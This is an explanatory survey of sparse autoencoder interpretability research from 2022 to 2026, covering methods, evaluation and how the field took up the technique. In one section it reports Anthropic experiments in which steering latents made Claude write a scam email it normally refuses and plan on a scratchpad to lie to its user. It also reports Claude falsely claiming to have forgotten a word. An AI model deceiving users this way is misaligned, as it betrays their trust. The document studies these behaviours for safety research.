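# Sparse autoencoders and the convergence of interpretability research, 2022–2026

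## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it meant to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts that people can name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. After the AI company Anthropic published work on SAEs in 2023 and 2024, much of the field made them its main focus. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. People still disagree about whether the field followed good evidence or copied a prestigious laboratory, and the answer depends a good deal on what an SAE computes and what its builders hoped to get from it.

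### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Some activations come straight from neurons, simple units that each output one number. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and many researchers think that networks represent properties of the input as directions in such a space. A property represented in this way, such as the text being in Arabic script, is called a feature.

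Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for just one feature. If each one did, reading a network would be tedious but straightforward. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

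The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a different combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. With nearly perpendicular directions, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom active together.

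In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it began to pack in extra ones despite the interference between them. The demonstration is clean, but the experimenters invented the features, and they wrote that it was very unclear how much carries over to real models.

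Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they first tried to train models without it. They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly for A and has to guess among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. After this, they stopped trying to train a model with monosemantic neurons and turned to analysing one that was already trained.

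### How the autoencoder works

The analysis they chose is a form of sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe each data point as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In an SAE the entries are directions in activation space. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for every entry:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a latent, and its value measures how strongly the latent is active. The decoder multiplies each dictionary entry by the value of its latent and adds up the results:

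x̂ = b + D f(x)

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, b is a constant offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionary normally has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

During training the language model itself stays fixed. The training procedure feeds the SAE billions of activations and adjusts W, c, D and b to minimise

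‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' values, multiplied by a number λ that the experimenter sets. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that without the second term, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything in it, whereas a high λ leaves few latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers never specify what a latent should mean.

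A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the activation be (1.2, 1.6), let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold three entries of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For any t between 0 and 2, adding t times (0.6, 0.8), 1.2 − 0.6t times (1, 0) and 1.6 − 0.8t times (0, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly. The coefficients add up to 2.8 − 0.4t. With t at 0 the description uses two entries and the sum is 2.8; with t at 2 it uses only (0.6, 0.8) and the sum is 2.0. All these descriptions are exact, but the penalty is lowest for the single entry. If the network really does have a feature along (0.6, 0.8), the penalty selects the description that identifies it over an equally accurate one that does not.

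The penalty also makes coefficients too small. If the entry (0.6, 0.8) has coefficient a and λ is 0.1, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 1.95 instead of 2.

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of coefficients | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 of (1, 0) and 1.6 of (0, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 2.0 of (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
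| 1.95 of (0.6, 0.8) | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |

The best solution therefore slightly underestimates the feature's strength. The shortfall is λ/2 whatever that strength is, so a feature weaker than 0.05 would vanish. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the same latents active and searched for the values that would best rebuild the activation. In SAEs with the penalty above, these values were higher on average than the original ones, as expected if training had pushed the originals too low.

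The penalty can also be lowered without any gain in sparsity. If the third entry could grow to (6, 8), a coefficient of 0.2 would rebuild the activation and the penalty would fall to a tenth of its value. The usual remedy, described in the Google DeepMind paper *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), is to hold every entry at length 1.

So far the coefficients have come from solving for the best answer, but a real encoder has to compute them in one pass by multiplying by W, adding an offset and setting negative values to zero. If the rows of W simply copy the dictionary, the three latents score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. These are all positive, so all three latents stay active and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), double the activation. Subtracting 1.6 from each score silences the two unwanted latents but also reduces the wanted one from 2.0, its correct value, to 0.4. Training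 finds better weights than these copies, but the conflict between silencing unwanted latents and measuring wanted ones accurately remains.

Classical dictionary learning avoids the conflict by solving a separate optimisation for each data point. Bricken and colleagues decided against it, partly because an encoder scales more easily to billions of examples. They also worried that the classical methods might be too strong, and would recover features that the model cannot read from its activations. An SAE does roughly the same arithmetic as one of the model's layers of neurons.

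### The variants

Much of the technical work of 2024 tried to resolve the encoder's conflict. Gao and colleagues adopted the TopK SAE, which keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. With k = 1, it gives exactly 2.0 in the example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each latent. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass unchanged. The JumpReLU penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their size. With thresholds at 1.7, this SAE would also give 2.0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU rebuilt the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, at least as faithfully as TopK at the same sparsity. The gain was in accuracy, since their human and automated raters found the latents of the different types about equally easy to interpret.

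A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. The design comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and was meant to put general features in the small inner dictionaries and specific features in the outer ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run.

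A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built transcoders for the layers that contain a language model's neurons. Tracing a computation through such a layer with SAE features is hard, because a typical feature draws on a huge number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response. A transcoder replaces the layer with a wider, sparsely active one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines the two kinds researchers now use. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer of neurons, and a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer and predicts its contribution to the outputs of all later layers.

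Choosing an encoder involves an assumption about how the network arranges its features. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, while a TopK latent is active within a wedge of directions. A concept with another shape, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, may fit neither, and the SAE can then miss it or split it up.

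### Naming the latents and scoring the SAE

Training produces a numbered list of latents without labels. To name one, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they share. These passages can mislead, though, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning at their highest activations and show a mixture of meanings only at lower ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from the whole range of activations.

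No one can do this by hand for millions of latents, so a language model does most of the labelling. It receives passages together with the latent's values and writes a short description. A model then uses only the description to predict the latent's values on new passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" earned a high score because it covers every case in which the latent is active, although it also covers every other "stop", where the latent is inactive.

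The three standard measures are label quality, sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity, usually written L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. Reconstruction is the squared error, often divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. A small error can still remove something the model needs, so researchers also insert the rebuilt activation into the running model and record how much worse its predictions become. Many papers express this as the share of performance recovered, where zero is the model's performance with the activation wiped out. A high score on this scale can still mean a large loss in performance. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that scores 98.2%, but GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

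A good balance of sparsity and reconstruction also doesn't prove much by itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, one for practically every direction in the space, would reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single active latent without making it any easier to understand. *SAEBench* (2025), a shared set of tests, therefore adds measures closer to practical use, such as whether a few latents are enough to classify texts and whether switching latents off removes a piece of knowledge. It also checks for absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specialised latent activates instead. Researchers also began to study how far any of these scores can be trusted.

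### The supervised alternative

Linear probes, a much older and simpler tool, also read properties from activations. To build one for toxic language, for example, a researcher collects texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, records the activation x for each, and fits weights w and an offset a so that σ(w·x + a) gives the probability that the text is toxic. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result is one direction for one property, which the researcher chose in advance.

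Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels. It learns thousands or millions of directions at once, and researchers name them afterwards. However, a given property may not have a latent of its own. In the two-dimensional example, labelled examples would lead a probe to the direction (0.6, 0.8) if that direction carried the property. An SAE would have an entry there only if the entry helped to lower the loss over all the text it trained on, most of which has nothing to do with toxicity.

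The two methods become alternatives when someone uses an SAE to detect a property known in advance, fitting the classifier to latents instead of raw activations. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 labelled datasets, fitting a classifier to each latent separately and keeping the best one for each dataset. The best latent beat the best single number in the raw activation, but that is a weak baseline, since an ordinary probe can combine all the numbers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the proper comparison is with a supervised probe on the original activations, with the same information available to both.

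That comparison is likely to be hard for SAEs because the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they cannot contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. An SAE can still do better if it puts the information into a form that lets a classifier learn from fewer labels or that a person can check more easily. It may also find a property that nobody had thought to label, which a test on labelled data would not measure. Much of the later argument over SAEs is about how much each of these points matters.

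### Two hopes

One hope was that the dictionary entries would be the variables the network actually computes with. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They took no position on whether models are made of features in any deep sense, but similar latents had appeared in two models trained from different random starting points, which they read as a sign that features exist beyond a single model.

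A readable latent is far from enough to establish this. Lamsiyah and colleagues require separate evidence that the original model uses the variable, and even a successful edit may not provide it. They describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations along one direction. That direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that drove the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore worked through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

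The other hope was that SAEs would be good enough tools for safety work. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition should let researchers, among other things, monitor a network for a particular feature or steer the network, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. For this purpose, the test is whether an SAE does a practical job better than the baseline, the simpler method it would replace. A latent can pass that test even if the explanation of its role in the model is wrong.

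The two hopes were tied together in their most ambitious form. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all the features in a model, because a complete list might support claims about what the model will never do and reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. They expected the list to include a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deceivers, so they aimed to show that such features play no part in certain of the model's computations. This argument requires the true features, and very nearly all of them. Watching for one known danger requires far less of an SAE, perhaps a single reliable latent, but people can also collect labelled examples of a known danger and train a probe.

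## Where did the method come from, and what did Anthropic show?

The idea of the sparse autoencoder came from neuroscience by way of research on word meanings. Anthropic did not invent the method and was not the first to train a sparse autoencoder on a language model. A small group outside the company published similar results about three weeks before Anthropic did. To judge whether the field copied Anthropic, readers need to know what was already public and how much of Anthropic's evidence other researchers could check.

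### From vision to word vectors

Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that a system will learn similar responses if it has to describe natural scenes with only a few active units. They trained a dictionary on small patches of photographs, rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalising activity, and many of the resulting entries looked like short edges. In 1997 they studied dictionaries with more entries than the patches had pixels. An SAE has essentially the same objective and also uses an oversized dictionary.

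Language researchers borrowed the technique for word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them. A word such as "tie" has several senses but only one vector. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover them. The later idea of superposition is similar, with features in place of senses. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find similar structure in word vectors, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

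These projects attracted much less attention than SAEs later did. In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a stronger reason to pursue the method. If superposition is real, it makes sense to try recovering many sparse directions from few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues listed this as one of three strategies, along with building models without superposition and combining the two.

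### The work outside Anthropic

A group at Conjecture, an AI safety company, was the first to concentrate on the autoencoder. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which cites Anthropic's results as its motivation. They generated artificial activations from a known set of features and tested whether an SAE would find those features. The SAE found them, contrary to some of their initial expectations.

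The results of a test like this can be checked against a right answer, which isn't possible with a real language model. However, the test only shows that the method works when the data are sparse sums of directions. The technique worked poorly on real models at first, but a later update reported promising signs for very small ones.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other people had to rewrite it to check the result. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the experiment on artificial data and made new code public. It also mentions replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken, who worked at Anthropic and had commented on Conjecture's report. In June 2023 another post extended the replication to small transformers. According to Bricken and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith partly replicated the work, as did Robert Huben. Smith then trained an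 SAE on a six-layer model and found readable latents, including one for dollar signs in the typesetting language LaTeX. Cunningham added automated labelling.

The results appeared in September 2023 as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists affiliations with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, a safety organisation where Sharkey now worked. Huben lists none. Nobody lists Anthropic, which is easy to get wrong in retrospect because Cunningham is also an author of Anthropic's 2024 paper. The version published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, has the names in a different order and is cited here as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

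Cunningham and colleagues used small models from the Pythia family, whose weights EleutherAI had released. They applied their SAEs mainly to the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for the automated labelling, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions. They scored the latents against four alternatives: the individual dimensions of the activation; random directions; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most; and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions.

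The latents scored far better than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 ICA was about as good, and in the last layer the SAE offered hardly any improvement. The absolute scores were also modest. The correlations between predicted and true activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five latents in one dictionary, which were listed in arbitrary order.

A second experiment tested whether the latents affect the model's output. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives someone a snack. The experimenters recorded the latents from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied those values into the original run, a few latents at a time, until the model's predictions came close to those of the Vanessa version. This took fewer and smaller edits than the same procedure with PCA directions, another way of dividing up the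 same activations. The comparison covered only one narrow task.

Cunningham and colleagues also reported limitations. Replacing one layer's activations in the smallest model with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. In SAEs trained on layers of neurons, many latents never became active. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations, which counts against the hope of finding the network's own variables.

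Other researchers could check almost all of this because the models, training text and code were public, and a training run took less than an hour on one GPU. However, the paper does not compare SAEs with linear probes trained on labelled examples, or test whether SAEs are more useful than simpler tools on a practical task.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023

Anthropic's team had been working on the problem in parallel. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on the sparse autoencoder when their own team was exploring it as one of several approaches. The two groups also read each other's work, and Anthropic's team thanks Cunningham, Ewart, Huben, Smith and Olshausen for comments in its acknowledgements. The two papers are therefore not fully independent, but their agreement was still some evidence because the teams used different language models and different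 ways of rating latents.

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, small enough to study in detail. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents. Of these latents, 168 were active on none of 100 million test tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups, so their later analyses cover 3,636 latents. The common summary that Anthropic split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features comes from the full count of 4,096.

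Anthropic's researchers began with a few latents whose meaning a computer program can verify, such as one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched this latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, contained a latent whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. The researchers said they had picked these cases because they were easy to analyse.

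To assess the typical latent, Anthropic relied on human ratings. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific explanation that fitted the data. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he could not form a hypothesis for the median neuron. The gap is very large, but it rests on one rater from inside the team and a sample of 162 latents and neurons. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who has looked at many latents might recognise one from its pattern of activity.

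The automated ratings also favored latents. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted the activity of latents from their descriptions much better than it predicted the activity of neurons. Claude also judged, from the description alone, which next tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The latents might have reflected patterns in the text and nothing about the model, so Anthropic's researchers ran a control experiment. They randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. This SAE mostly found latents for single tokens, along with others that the researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training had given the model's activations more structure than the text alone would produce.

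The most interesting result for the case against probes involved base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. Two of these separated letters from digits. The researchers were puzzled by the third until they decoded the strings on which it was most active and found ordinary text. A probe would have needed labelled examples of this distinction, which nobody would have thought to collect. Bricken and colleagues called this division of latents in larger dictionaries feature splitting. It leaves no obvious size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary.

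Anthropic's researchers felt least able to say how much of the layer the SAE explained. The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of performance, and the largest one recovered 94.5%. They warned against taking either figure at face value, because each further percentage point may require many more latents. They had no reliable way to measure how good a dictionary was and described themselves as "wandering in the dark". The model they studied also had only one layer, so its neurons affect the output almost linearly, which makes features more likely to be directions there than in a deeper model.

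Anthropic's researchers expected cost to be the main obstacle. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model under study. They predicted that much of mechanistic interpretability would become a scaling problem, which large AI companies, including Anthropic, had experience with.

Outsiders could verify much of the paper. Anthropic used a public collection of text so that others could reproduce the experiments, published an interactive catalogue of the latents in 90 dictionaries, and invited outside comments. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team when it stepped back from SAEs in 2025, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model with open weights. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate and released two trained SAEs and a tutorial. However,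 more than half of his latents were very rarely active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

As in the September paper, there was no probe and no downstream task. The comparison was narrower, because the ratings compared latents only with neurons and left out PCA and ICA. Neurons were a reasonable baseline for a paper about whether a better unit of analysis exists, but they were also easy to beat, since the method was designed to fix their known defect.

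### *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024

No one yet knew whether the method would work on a model that people actually use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's middle-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were inactive on all 10 million test tokens.

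| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents left | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting at a much larger scale, where a single latent for the city becomes several narrower ones. Larger dictionaries also contained latents for concepts missing from smaller ones, including a group for earthquakes.

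The latents were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. The most famous was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE had trained only on text. Another latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

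Templeton and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in reasoning. To name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento. The five latents that mattered most to the answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most strongly active on the prompt, so it would have been easy to miss in a list of the most active latents. Templeton and colleagues described the example as somewhat cherry-picked and said that some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

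In a broader test, Anthropic compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, using a larger Claude model to write descriptions and predict activity from them. The latents were again much easier to interpret. Anthropic also asked a model to rate how well a latent's description fitted the text on which it was active. Anyone using a latent to detect a concept needs to know whether the concept is present when the latent is active, which these ratings measure, and whether the latent is reliably active when the concept is present. The second is harder to test, and Anthropic left it mostly to later work.

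The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own latent if its name occurred more often in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly lower than one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents. A combination of broader latents can still represent such a concept. But listing every feature in a model, which was the original ambition, would apparently take an enormous amount of compute, and the rare, dangerous knowledge that safety researchers would most want to find needs the largest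 dictionaries.

#### What the safety results amounted to

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, security flaws, scam emails and biological weapons. They tested several by steering, which meant holding a latent at a multiple of its highest observed value. With the scam-email latent at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a message asking for a million dollars, which it normally refused to do. With a latent for secrecy at five times its maximum, Claude reasoned on a scratchpad and planned to lie to the user.

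One case study came closer to a practical use. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally claimed that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply, and raising it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. This shows that the SAE contained directions that can change a dishonest answer, but not that anyone could reliably detect dishonesty by monitoring them.

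Anthropic's researchers wrote that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety" and described the latents as only plausibly useful. They were not surprised to find a latent for deception, which Elhage and colleagues had expected. The open questions were when such latents become active and what the model does with them.

The paper includes a small comparison with a simpler method. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues took the positive and negative examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and steering with most of them failed even where the latent had worked. But they had used only a handful of examples, sometimes one of each kind, far fewer than a probe normally gets. They acknowledged that their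 results apply only when examples are scarce and said it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage mattered in practice.

Part of Anthropic's argument for SAEs was that they save work. An SAE has to be trained only once, after which a researcher can find a direction for a new concept with one or two well-chosen prompts and no new dataset. However, the paper did not compare SAEs with a probe trained on ample data, or with a carefully written prompt as a way of changing behaviour. Its main text demonstrated steering with individual transcripts and gave no success rate over many prompts.

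More basically, Anthropic's researchers had no principled way to weigh reconstruction against sparsity. They trained their dictionaries on data that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, and they said the dictionaries gave an incomplete account of the model.

#### What other researchers could verify

Sonnet was closed, so nobody outside Anthropic could rerun these experiments. Anthropic did not report the model's size, left units off some plots and used a simplified tokeniser, citing safety and competition. Readers could browse an online catalogue of latents and judge each label against the passages on which the latent was active. But they could not insert the reconstructions into the model, count how often steering failed or train a probe on the same activations.

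Outsiders could only train SAEs on other models, which could test whether the method scales but could not settle whether a particular latent in Claude did what Anthropic said it did. The evidence was therefore easiest to check for the one-layer model and hardest for the commercial one, whose results were more impressive. Researchers who took up SAEs after May 2024 because of the Sonnet results were largely trusting Anthropic's competence and honesty. They had some reason to, since the company had published its own caveats and its earlier results had held up at least roughly on other models.

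### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the Golden Gate Bridge latent was held at a high value. The demonstration lasted about 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, this version suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In the paper, Claude had described itself as the bridge when the same latent was set to ten times its maximum. Anthropic stressed that it had neither instructed the model to play a part nor trained it further.

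People shared the conversations widely, and the demonstration became probably the best-known product of mechanistic interpretability. It was funny and needed no background to understand. The paper also won praise outside the research field. In a blog post, under the heading *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Simon Willison credited Anthropic with "Big advances in the field of LLM interpretability" and called the latents for flattery and sarcastic praise "delightful". His reaction is only one example, but he singled out individual latents, and a striking latent is much easier to share than a reconstruction error or a dead-latent count.

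The demonstration let thousands of people confirm that changing one direction has a large and recognisable effect on what Claude writes. It could not show how Claude uses that direction at ordinary strength, because the intervention pushed the latent far outside its normal range. It also could not show whether an SAE was necessary. Someone with access to the activations could have collected a few hundred sentences about the bridge and a few hundred about other things, computed the difference between the average activations for each set, and steered with that. Anthropic had the model and the compute to run this comparison on Claude, and nobody outside the company could.

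## Through which channels did the method spread?

Most people who took up SAEs never worked with Claude. They read Anthropic's papers and notes, downloaded dictionaries that someone else had trained, joined a mentor's project, or took a job at a laboratory that already used the method. Newcomers can get evidence through any of these routes, meaning results that they could check and that might have counted against SAEs. But the same routes can lead to more SAE papers just because the work has become easier to do, easier to supervise or better for a career, which isn't evidence that the method works.

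### Monthly notes and rival laboratories

Between its two long papers, Anthropic's team posted short, informal updates on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. These contained practical advice that research papers tend to leave out. In the April 2024 instalment of *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly and colleagues gave a full recipe for training an SAE, including the starting weights, the learning rate and a suggested value for λ.

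Conerly's group thought its most important change was to the sparsity penalty. The new penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its entry, so researchers no longer have to hold the entries at length 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, stretching (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8) cut the coefficient from 2.0 to 0.2, but the new penalty stays at 2.0 because it multiplies 0.2 by the new length of 10. With the whole recipe, less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

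Other groups followed these instructions closely. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire report that they tuned one coefficient and otherwise used the settings from Anthropic's April update. Newer types of SAE did better on some measures, but the researchers worried that these types produced some latents that are active far too often. Investigating this would have delayed their first release, so they chose "simplicity & velocity".

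The advice Goodfire adopted was good, but it covered only how to lower the training loss. Conerly's group had warned of this limit and said that the loss is not what anyone ultimately cares about. The group generally accepted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. Someone who followed the recipe could expect an SAE that trained well, but could not tell from the recipe whether the SAE would be useful.

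Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Anthropic's advice before adopting it. In its first progress update of 2024, the team credited Anthropic's updates as its inspiration and said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. In January Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra training term that pushes dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. DeepMind's researchers found that this did worse than resampling, an older remedy that restarts dead latents with new weights. Ghost grads became competitive when they scaled the term by the proportion of dead latents, but they still saw no compelling reason to switch. The only part of Anthropic's February advice they kept was one optimiser setting, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. By April Anthropic used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because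 its new training method left so few dead latents.

These checks show that DeepMind's team did not simply defer to Anthropic. However, most of them concerned how to train SAEs, and they have little bearing on whether scaling SAEs deserved to be a main goal. The closest the team came to a practical test was using SAE latents to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. In some cases these worked better than existing steering vectors, and in others the team struggled to match them.

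Anthropic also received corrections from other researchers. In *Open Source Replication and Commentary* (2023), Neel Nanda reported that the rarely active latents in his SAE nearly all detected the same direction. When he trained a new SAE with weights constrained to be perpendicular to that direction, it formed another cluster of rare latents around a different direction. Adly Templeton and two colleagues cited his observation on the Transformer Circuits Thread in February 2024, when they discussed dying latents. Another researcher used Nanda's code to train the *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, a set of SAEs for a small open-weight OpenAI model, and put them online.

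Anthropic's team published doubts about the method as well as advice in its notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In January 2024 it wrote that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features". The April update summarised a finding by Wes Gurnee, an outside researcher, that SAE reconstructions disturb a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do. In the same update, Tom Henighan compared superposition with caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a substance but helped Sadi Carnot analyse steam engines. Henighan thought that superposition might well be disproven too but could still be useful. Anthropic's name probably drew people to these notes, but regular readers would have learned much about the method's possible flaws.

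Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also built on Anthropic's work, using the SAE design from its 2023 paper as their baseline. In one set of experiments, they followed the April update in finding the lowest error an SAE can reach with a given amount of computing. They called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach even if its latents are no better, so they also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling.

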